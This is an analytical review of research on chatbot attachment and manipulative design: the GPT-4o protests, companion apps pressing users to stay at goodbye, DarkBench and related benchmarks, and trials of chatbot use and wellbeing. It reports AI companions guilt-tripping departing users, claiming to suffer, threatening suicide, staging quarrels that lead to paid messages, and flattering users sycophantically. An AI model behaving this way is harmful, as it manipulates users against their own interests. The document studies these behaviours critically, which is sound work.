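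OpenAI has also made changes that its most attached customers hated. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models during a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A company intent on deepening attachment would be unlikely to do this. A family had sued OpenAI over a teenager's suicide the month before, so fear of litigation may explain the change just as well as principle does. Either explanation would support the view that something restrains the incentive to make users dependent.

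### Adults who want the attachment

Even if companies profit from attachment and little restrains them, it doesn't follow that anyone should stop them, because some people value the attachment. A widow who talks to an AI companion every evening may know exactly what it is, have considered the alternatives, and prefer it to silence. On the autonomy argument, regulators should not tell her she is wrong.

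Some clinicians partly support this. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, that people who are socially ostracised or neurodivergent might use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills, or to track their thoughts as they would in a journal. She also warned that some users could grieve its loss as they would a friend's. After China restricted humanlike companions in July 2026, the therapist in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* defended the comfort they give. Zhang (2026), in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void*, argued that policymakers should look for ways to support the people who seek that comfort. American Action Forum points to studies in which companions reduced loneliness, and favours light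 rules aimed at specific harms, though it accepts that some companions manipulate users who try to leave.

ITIF goes further and rejects the vocabulary of addiction. When the European Commission proposed a law covering addictive design in November 2026, Patrick Grady, who heads ITIF's European technology work, called it a "made-up category". In a statement issued by ITIF (2026), Grady argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission had no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television. Ambrose similarly objects to comparisons with tobacco, because every cigarette contains the same harmful compounds, while chatbots differ from one another and research has not linked them to health damage on that scale.

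ITIF is right that "addictive" gains authority by implying a diagnosis that doesn't exist. But a person can struggle to stop doing something without having a disease, and a seller can exploit that struggle. The comparison with books is also weaker than it looks, because a novel is the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot can use what a user has told it to produce a new reason to stay when they are about to leave.

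### Children and the limits of choice

Appeals to autonomy are harder to make for children, so Ambrose relies mainly on parents. States had introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills by August 2026, and Ambrose argues that many of them copy failed rules for social media. Ambrose would instead let parents set a "child flag" once on a device to tell apps that the user is a minor, and give parents controls over time, privacy and content. Ambrose also supports more research, disclosure of paid content, and crisis referrals when a child talks about suicide, and says that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for effective regulation.

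Ambrose opposes age checks for all users, bans for minors, government time limits and bans on sycophancy. Children can get round a time limit by opening a second account. A ban for minors would force adults to prove their age, and would cut young people off from round-the-clock help in places where mental health professionals are scarce. Children commonly form one-sided attachments, as with Elmo from *Sesame Street*, and these can help them develop an identity.

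The practical objections to bans and time limits are strong, but the objection to rules on sycophancy is weaker. Ambrose argues that the word is too vague because one user might find "please" and "thank you" polite and another might find them sycophantic. But sycophancy is usually defined as involving a loss of accuracy or good advice, and saying "please" doesn't make an answer less accurate or its advice worse. Relying on parents also has a drawback, which is that they may set a time limit without knowing what the child is attached to. Ambrose objects on privacy grounds to a bill that would have platforms collect logs of children's conversations. Not collecting them protects a teenager who needs to ask something in private, but it also leaves parents with less information.

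### The protests over GPT-4o

The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, first in August 2025 and then for good in February 2026, are among the clearest signs of demand for a particular chatbot. Users organised under the hashtag #keep4o. TechRadar reported calls to cancel subscriptions at the second retirement, and Quiroz-Gutierrez found users trying to build their own versions through the API, which suggests that they did more than merely like the product.

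*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business.

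Many users also objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention rights or consent (27.7% against 14.9%), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. About half of the posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced", made claims about rights, but there were only 31 of these posts, too few to put much weight on.

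Wu followed the movement for eight months, collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts, and sorted them with a language model. About 40% of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and some gave two. Among the posts that gave reasons, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. These figures partly support the autonomy argument, because many protesters gave the kinds of reasons that customers give when a company discontinues a good tool, and the protesters were not simply lonely people in distress.

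The figures give less support to the argument that competition restrains companies. Only 2% of the posts in Wu's study were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them. Lai suggests this is because users saw their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so they couldn't imagine taking it to another company and protest was their only option. If attached users respond to a worse product by pleading with its maker, the threat of losing them does little to restrain the company.

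Both samples consist of people who chose to post under a campaign's hashtag, and in Wu's the average account posted ten times. OpenAI's figure that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day is biased the other way, because only paying customers could choose it. If about one user in twelve pays, as Faisal estimated later in 2026, the share among paying users was probably a little over 1%. OpenAI (2026) said people had wanted more time to move creative work to newer models and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. It responded by adding controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and promised a version for over-18s on the principle of "treating adults like adults".

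Critics reply that people's desire for a product doesn't show that it is good for them, since people protest losing things they are dependent on as well as things that help them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of the complaint that GPT-4o's successors were cold, suggests reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgement that the new models were less capable. It also reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the protests may partly reflect the model's effect on its users. But this reply would also allow a regulator to dismiss any complaint from anyone who has grown fond of a product.

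In an August 2025 post reproduced in Kellogg (2025), Altman wrote that OpenAI would be proud of a product people relied on heavily if, over years, they were moving towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives. He wrote that it would be bad if ChatGPT left people feeling better while nudging them away from their long-term well-being, or if they wanted to use it less and felt unable to. Anthropic uses a similar standard, which is whether users would endorse their reliance if they reflected on it. Both companies therefore accept that daily use, renewals and protests cannot settle whether a product is good for its users.

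### What would separate the two views

Company accounts could settle the dispute over costs. The cost argument holds for subscriptions if companies lose money on the 10% of subscribers who send the most messages, even with usage limits, but fails if those subscribers are profitable, with or without advertising revenue.

Companies' release decisions are better evidence of their priorities than their statements. Sooner or later a test will show that a new version gives better advice but brings people back less often. Those who think market pressures restrain companies expect them to usually release such a version, while critics expect them to hold it back or make it warmer first. OpenAI's tiers allow another comparison, because ChatGPT carries advertisements on the free tier but not on Plus. If it began to prolong conversations only on the free tier, revenue would be the obvious explanation.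 Similar behaviour on both tiers would be harder to interpret, since preference training can make a model prolong conversations with all users.

To help answer the question of autonomy, researchers could ask former GPT-4o users, a year after its retirement, whether they are glad to be without it. Relief would suggest that many had been dependent, while lasting regret from people whose lives are otherwise going well would suggest that OpenAI took away something of value.

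Outsiders can test whether cost restrains a chatbot sold for a flat fee, without the company's cooperation, by telling the chatbot they are leaving and reading its reply. If cost governs its behavior, it should just say goodbye, because every further message costs the company money.

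## Whether AI products use designs that hold users

Research on dark patterns, or design tricks, began with websites. The designer Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010, and a group led by Colin Gray later sorted the tricks into five kinds. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) draws on this classification. Nagging repeatedly interrupts people with the same request. Obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be, as when a customer can sign up online but must phone to cancel. Sneaking hides or delays information, such as a fee that appears only at the last step. Interface interference makes one choice more prominent than another. Forced action makes people do something extra, such as creating an account, to get what they came for.

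Researchers could count these tricks because they sit in fixed pages and menus. Arunesh Mathur's team crawled about 11,000 shopping websites, and Linda Di Geronimo's team examined 240 popular mobile apps. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that 95% of those apps contained at least one dark pattern and that the average app had more than seven. In experiments, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz found that mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who signed up for a dubious service. Aggressive versions provoked a backlash, but people often didn't notice the mild ones.

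### When the pattern is part of the conversation

Chatbot companies use the older kind of dark pattern too. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a 2025 message in which Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose everything, including "the love that we shared". This is confirmshaming, the use of emotional language in a dialog box to make people feel bad about declining or leaving. The message is fixed text, so somebody at the company must have written or approved it.

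A language model, by contrast, writes a new reply each time, based partly on what the user has told it. A man who mentioned his divorce on Monday might be told on Friday, when he tries to end the chat, that he of all people should know how it feels when someone walks out. No designer wrote that sentence, and the next user won't see it. An investigator can find a pre-ticked box by looking at a web page, but to find replies like this one she has to hold many conversations, and someone then has to judge which replies are unacceptable.

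Shi and colleagues point out that praise, agreement and intimacy can also pressure people, much as shaming does. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Watchdog* that manipulative replies come mixed in with helpful ones, so users may not know which to distrust.

Luguri and Strahilevitz reserved the term "dark patterns" for interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. Shi and colleagues drop that condition, because outsiders often can't tell whether a company designed a behaviour or the model picked it up in training. This makes dark patterns easier to identify, but finding one doesn't show that the company intended it.

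### Goodbyes on six companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tests what companion apps do when a user wants to leave. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, since a user can simply close the app. Users said farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and the share rose above half among some of the longest conversations. A goodbye is a clear sign that the user is leaving, and it comes while the app can still reply.

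In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-4o simulated the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, using a new profile or conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two of them independently coded the 1,200 replies and agreed on nearly all.

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too early or hinted at something the user would miss by going. Others claimed that the companion would suffer, demanded an answer to a question, or carried on as if the user had said nothing. In others, the companion described itself holding the user back.

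At least one of these tactics appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None appeared on the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated social purpose). The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

Software wrote the user's side of these farewells, though the paper describes them as real. The rates therefore show how the apps respond to new users, and someone who has used an app for two years might get a different reply.

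Even so, the results suggest that computing costs do not stop companion apps from prolonging conversations. Replika sells subscriptions and was not among the apps with advertisements, so an extra message brought it no direct revenue, yet nearly a third of its replies pressed the user to stay. One possible reason is that the test profiles were new, and a company may accept the cost of a few more messages if they help turn a new user into a subscriber.

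### How long people stayed, and why

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated on a 100-point scale how inclined they would be to stop using it.

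| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed | Inclination to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too early | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Companion will suffer | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Demand for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Something to miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
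| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was a hint that the user would miss something, in which Jessie mentioned "one more thing" before the user left. People who received it sent an average of 3.6 messages afterward, compared with 0.2 after a neutral goodbye. The largest reported increase in engagement was fourteenfold, partly because people wrote almost nothing after a neutral goodbye. In absolute terms, the hint added about three messages and 80 seconds.

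Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the longer stays. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint. Anger led people to write more but not to stay longer, which is consistent with a quick protest before leaving. In a review of 250 conversations in which people had answered a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One participant, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST".

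In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it works even on users who haven't formed an attachment.

The researchers told these participants when to say goodbye, so none of them had a pressing reason to leave. A delay of a minute and a half is not dependence, and because each experiment covered a single session, the experiments can't show whether such delays become a habit.

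The ratings in the last column partly support the argument that bad treatment drives customers away. Replies that held the user back or claimed the companion would suffer made people much more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. But the hint, which kept people longest, had no significant effect on any of these ratings. A company could drop the cruder tactics, keep the hint and lose little goodwill.

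### Sixteen romances with chatbots

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, looked at whole relationships rather than the one moment the farewell test captures. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romance with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared chat excerpts in response to prompts about moments such as a bedtime conversation. Most participants had used companion apps, but six had their romance with a general assistant (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok).

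Chen and Hiniker sorted what the chatbots did into three groups. In the first, which they call "manufacturing intimacy", the chatbots moved the relationship along quickly, agreed with almost everything and claimed to be real. One woman, who used Claude and Gemini, said her romance began when the AI signed off an essay by thanking its "human partner" and then asked whether she was willing.

Chatbots also fostered co-dependency by seeming needy, promising to always be there, and ending nearly every message with a question. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He then began asking what worried it.

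The third group is violations of the user's boundaries, including jealousy, unwanted sexual talk and staged quarrels. On the app BIMOBIMO, a woman's AI boyfriend would block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more. In the most extreme case, a companion on Character.AI threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it.

Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" for the product's benefit rather than the user's. That impulse helps explain the polite answers in the farewell experiments. People who comfort an anxious partner, or soften a goodbye to avoid hurting someone, may do the same for software that imitates a person.

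A sample of 16 can show that a behaviour exists, what forms it takes and how it feels to the user, but not how common it is. If four of the 16 had reported staged quarrels, the true share among all such users could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 52%, even with a random sample. Chen and Hiniker instead recruited on Reddit, Discord and the Chinese platform RedNote, and approached some people who had already posted about their relationships. The participants then chose which excerpts to share. People with dramatic stories are probably more likely to post them, so the worst cases may be overrepresented.

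### Tests of general assistants

DarkBench is a set of 660 prompts that Kran and colleagues wrote, with help from language models, to provoke six kinds of behaviour:

- brand bias, or favouring the developer's own products
- user retention, or trying to make friends with the user
- sycophancy
- anthropomorphism, or presenting itself as a person
- harmful generation, such as writing misinformation on request
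- sneaking, which here means changing the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase

The researchers sent each prompt once to 14 models from five companies. Three of the 14 models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged all the answers, and human annotators checked a sample of 1,680. On average, the judges found the behaviour a prompt was meant to provoke in 48% of answers. The table gives the range across each developer's models.

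| Developer | Models tested | All six categories | User retention | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 30–36% | 41–84% | 1–4% |
| Google | 3 | 48–56% | 78–91% | 7–16% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 48–61% | 65–95% | 9–26% |
| Mistral | 2 | 56–59% | 65–93% | 23–32% |
| Meta | 1 | 61% | 97% | 24% |

Kran and colleagues note that models from the same company tend to have similar overall rates, and suggest that the rates may reflect the company's values and policies. The three models used as judges scored their own answers as well as those of other models, so they could have favoured themselves and models from the same company. The researchers checked for this and found a possible case, in which Google's judge was lenient about brand bias in Google's models.

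The 48% figure is a poor measure of how often assistants try to hold users. The most common behaviour was sneaking, at 79%, which has little to do with keeping anyone in a conversation. The "user retention" category averaged 77%, but in its prompts users ask for friendship and never try to leave the conversation. In one, the user describes an awful day, has nobody to talk to and "could really use a friend right now". An assistant that answers warmly is doing what the user asked, unless it also pretends to be human or to have feelings.

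Kran and colleagues also tested the models directly, without the hidden instructions that products such as ChatGPT add. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured rates are a poor guide to the assistants people use in late 2026.

Later tests focus on emotional conversations. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) gave 368 prompts to Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, and sorted the answers by whether they encouraged companionship, maintained boundaries or did neither. All four models encouraged companionship much more often than they maintained boundaries, though they differed markedly from one another.

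*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user trained on real people's messages. The simulated user confided more when the chatbot showed real understanding and withdrew when it judged, lectured or rushed. The most common failure was warmth without substance, and many chatbots were poor at challenging a user when that would have helped. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, which suggests that an immersive character isn't necessarily a supportive one. The benchmark measures how well a chatbot keeps someone company, not whether it tries to keep them from leaving.

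The newest of these tests, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (October 2026), covers 17 chatbots and 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts. The researchers had the user turn down each suggestion of outside help and counted the refusals before the chatbot stopped suggesting it. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent. The least persistent included all four Claude models, even though Anthropic's older models had the lowest rates on DarkBench, so a developer's rank depends heavily on what a test measures. A chatbot that stops suggesting outside help may simply be respecting the user's wishes. It encourages dependence if it offers itself as the support instead, which the researchers coded separately.

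### What users notice

Users could protect themselves from these patterns if they reliably noticed them. In a study presented at CHI 2026, a conference on human-computer interaction, Shi and colleagues showed eleven pairs of chatbot replies to 34 people aged 18 to 29. Only one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative.

Participants noticed blatant patterns much more often than mild ones. Of the 34, 31 objected to a character that turned sexual with a 14-year-old, and 31 objected to unrequested product recommendations. Only 19 noticed padding, meaning long answers and needless follow-up questions that prolong a conversation, and 17 noticed excessive flattery. The paper's two overall recognition rates don't match (82.9% of all cases, and about 7.5 of the 11 patterns per person), so its numbers support at most a rough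 ranking. Still, the ranking resembles the one from the farewell experiments, in which people resented a chatbot that role-played grabbing their arm but not one that promised one more thing.

People notice even less when nobody prompts them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns. Participants could flag anything manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the scripted patterns. They flagged sycophancy 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendation 77% of the time. Every participant used the scripted chatbot, so it's unclear how many would have followed the same advice from a neutral one.

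In the study by Shi and colleagues, participants who recognised a dark pattern still preferred the reply containing it 18% of the time. One liked a flattering estimate of their IQ despite knowing it was inflated. Such cases give some support to the argument that adults may knowingly choose a product that worries other people. But the argument applies only when people know what they are choosing, and half of the participants did not notice the flattery.

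### Companions and assistants compared

The evidence that products press people to stay is stronger for companion apps than for general assistants. In De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test, five of the six companion apps pressed users to stay after four ordinary exchanges, without any request for affection. The test left out general assistants, so there are no directly comparable rates for ChatGPT or Claude. DarkBench did test assistants, but the friendliness it recorded was mostly in response to prompts that asked for it.

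Assistants can still behave like companions. The man whose ChatGPT companion expressed a fear of abandonment was already in a romance with it. This suggests the two kinds of product mainly differ in their defaults, since a companion app supplies a devoted character from the start, while an assistant usually takes on that role as a relationship develops. But the user doesn't always initiate the romance. Another man said that his ChatGPT companion had flirted with him, and climbed into his bed in a scene he had set up, before they had any romantic relationship.

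Products can also hold people without putting any pressure on them. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Many were drawn by the ease of getting exactly what they wanted, such as endless new stories about a favourite character. Of the entries the researchers could classify, 125 were mainly about role-play, 86 about companionship and 13 about what they call "epistemic rabbit holes", which are closer to the ordinary use of an assistant. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, these numbers don't measure how common each type is among all users.

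### Design or by-product

Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold onto their users". Their interviews and chat excerpts show what the chatbots did, but not who decided they should do it. De Freitas and colleagues also describe platforms as exploiting farewells, but leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, developers' instructions or fine-tuning (further training for a particular use).

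Companions could plausibly plead with users to stay without having been designed to. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including novels, fan fiction and role-play, in which a lover seldom answers "I have to go" with "Okay, take care". A model playing a devoted girlfriend may plead simply because such scenes usually continue that way. The app reply in which Jessie seized the user's arm used asterisks, as role-players do to mark actions. Users also write many of the characters themselves. The companion that threatened suicide was a user's version of a book character with a mental illness. Training on users' ratings could make such replies more common without anyone intending it.

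The mix of tactics in the farewell study fits this explanation. A company that had tuned its farewells for profit would favor hinting that the user would miss something by leaving, which kept people in the conversation six times as long as a neutral goodbye and did not put them off. But only 16% of the manipulative replies used this tactic. About a third either claimed that the companion would suffer or held the user back, the two tactics that most made people want to quit. These replies look more like melodrama than a tested sales technique. However, regular users of role-play apps may enjoy melodrama more than the survey participants did, and a company that tracked only the number of messages would have little reason to remove it.

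The rates also do not follow the business model closely. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, both carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics. Five apps are too few to establish whether the rates and the business model are related.

Other evidence is harder to explain as an accident. Character.AI's account-deletion message was fixed text that appealed to love. BIMOBIMO set the message limit that made a quarrel lead to a sale, even if nobody planned the quarrel. One Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" after Character.AI recommended it. The company may not have written the character, and its software may have promoted it only because it was popular, but the company is responsible for what its software promotes.

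Flourish's companion simply says goodbye, which shows that the other apps could avoid the behaviour. Flourish is a single app with a different purpose, so it doesn't prove that the others chose to do otherwise. The farewell study has been public since August 2025, and any of the companies it names could cheaply repeat the test on its own app. A company that knows of the results and leaves the replies in place is choosing to keep them, whatever first produced them.

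Companies' instructions to their models would show whether anyone asked for reluctance to say goodbye, and their release tests would show whether anyone measured its effect. Outsiders can partly investigate the cause when an app uses another company's model. They can run the same character on that model without the app's instructions, then say goodbye to both versions. If only the app's version pleads with them to stay, the model alone is not the cause.

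## Whether dependence harms users and whether design causes it

A chatbot that delays a user's goodbye by a minute has not necessarily harmed them. Arguments about harm often conflate three claims: that heavy users are worse off than other people, that using chatbots makes people worse off, and that particular designs, such as a chatbot that behaves like a close friend, do more harm than plainer ones.

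Heavy chatbot users may be lonelier because chatbots make them lonely or because lonely people use chatbots more. To find out whether use causes harm, researchers have to change how much people use chatbots, preferably at random, and measure the effects. To find out whether a particular design is to blame, they have to give different versions to different people. A regulator who wants to ban a feature needs this second kind of evidence.

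### Heavy users are worse off

The most detailed evidence on heavy use comes from two linked studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a way of communicating with it (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a kind of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked).

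Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use" (compulsive use with bad consequences). The regression coefficients in the table estimate how strongly each factor is associated with a higher or lower final score when the other factors stay the same.

| Outcome | Scale | More time per day | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text |
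|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 | not significant | not significant |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

People who spent more time with ChatGPT did worse on all four measures. But the researchers randomly assigned each person's version of the chatbot, not how long they used it, so the link with time is only a correlation. "Heavy" use is also relative here, since participants averaged just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28.

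*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) adds that 2,539 people joined the trial, so fewer than four in ten completed it. The researchers also used software to label over 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT users for emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, so that no employee had to read them. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode, most showed almost none of these cues. The cues appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months the cues mostly held steady or became rarer, but they became more common for a small group. The data can't show whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives caused the increase.

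In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for company and confiding in them a year later. Those who kept up this kind of use reported lower wellbeing, and spending less time with other people in person accounted for most of this link. However, the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and final wellbeing in the same follow-up survey, so the results don't show which changed first. Some users may have turned to Character.AI after their friends moved away, for example.

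Some evidence suggests that distress often comes before dependence. Participants who were lonelier when the MIT trial began had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT during it. Shen and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, describe links from social exclusion to problematic chatbot use through loneliness and social anxiety. They also cite a study of teenagers' Reddit posts about Character.AI, in which emotional support was one of the two main reasons for starting. A teenager who goes to a chatbot for support probably already had a problem. The chatbot may still make it worse, but a survey of heavy users can't distinguish distress the chatbot caused from distress they already had.

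### What happens when people start or stop

Zhang and colleagues cite five studies suggesting that AI companions can reduce loneliness, give emotional support or help people feel heard. One is *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) by De Freitas and others, who also ran the farewell experiments. However, a companion could make users feel better after a conversation and still harm them over a year.

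Loneliness also fell slightly on average during the MIT trial, but so did socialising. Because every participant used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues had no comparison group and could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

A smaller trial did have such a group. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is awkward for anyone who thinks companions are inherently addictive, though the trial was small. With about 90 people in each group, it would more often than not miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread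 around the average.)

The best evidence that chatbot use itself does harm comes from an experiment in which people stopped using chatbots. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned about half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

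Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Two weeks after the experiment ended, its members were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the others. Their mood and general wellbeing did not differ significantly from the others' at either point.

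Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Some explained that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. If this explains the result, the harm comes from ChatGPT's usefulness, because people ask it questions they would otherwise ask relatives or colleagues. A chatbot could then cause this harm without feigning affection. The effect did not depend on the amount of daily use, although people who had used ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping.

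The results call for caution because participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks earned an $80 bonus for doing so. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The researchers adjusted for the missing answers, but they had to assume that dropouts would have answered like similar people who stayed. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most dependent. It therefore provides decent evidence about ordinary users but little about people who can't stop.

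### Trials that changed the chatbot's manner

The MIT trial used two voices to test the effect of design. At the same amount of daily use, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, the opposite of what critics would predict. But they also used ChatGPT more, averaging 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. If an engaging voice harms people by getting them to talk for longer, a comparison at equal time leaves out that harm. Phang and colleagues note that the engaging voice with no set topic was the most common condition among the heaviest-using tenth of participants.

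A later trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), tested friendliness much more precisely. The researchers identified a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with relationship-seeking, meaning humour, apparent emotion, claims of personal experience and interest in the user. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They produced five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

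The warmer versions produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, people who used them were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people who used the colder versions, felt 10 points more understood, and were 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Attachment peaked at the +0.5 setting and fell at the warmest setting, where the chatbot seems to have put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.28 on the same scale, and models were becoming more relationship-seeking each year.

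People rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, even though their sadness at parting grew over the same month. They never rated the warmer versions more helpful overall. This matters when companies choose models, because a test that lasts a few days measures a friendly chatbot's appeal when its advantage is greatest.

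Yet using a warmer chatbot for a month had no measurable effect on emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. The topic of conversation mattered slightly more. People assigned to discuss personal and emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people assigned to discuss politics. A comparison with a separate group who had used the chatbot only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and the political ones helped, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one-time or month-long use.

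Kirk and colleagues also looked for participants who became sadder at parting from the chatbot while enjoying it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. They found this pattern in 23%. They estimate that one more person would show it for every 23 given a warmer version rather than a colder one, and for every 11 given a warm version for emotional conversations rather than a cold one for politics. The participants who showed the pattern did not have a diagnosis, and some were probably just sorry that a paid study was ending. But the researchers assigned the design at random, so the extra cases are evidence that friendliness itself can produce an early sign of dependence.

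### Flattery and judgement

Sycophancy can do harm in a single conversation by making someone more confident in a bad decision. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

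To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. After eight exchanges, people with the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change. They also trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher.

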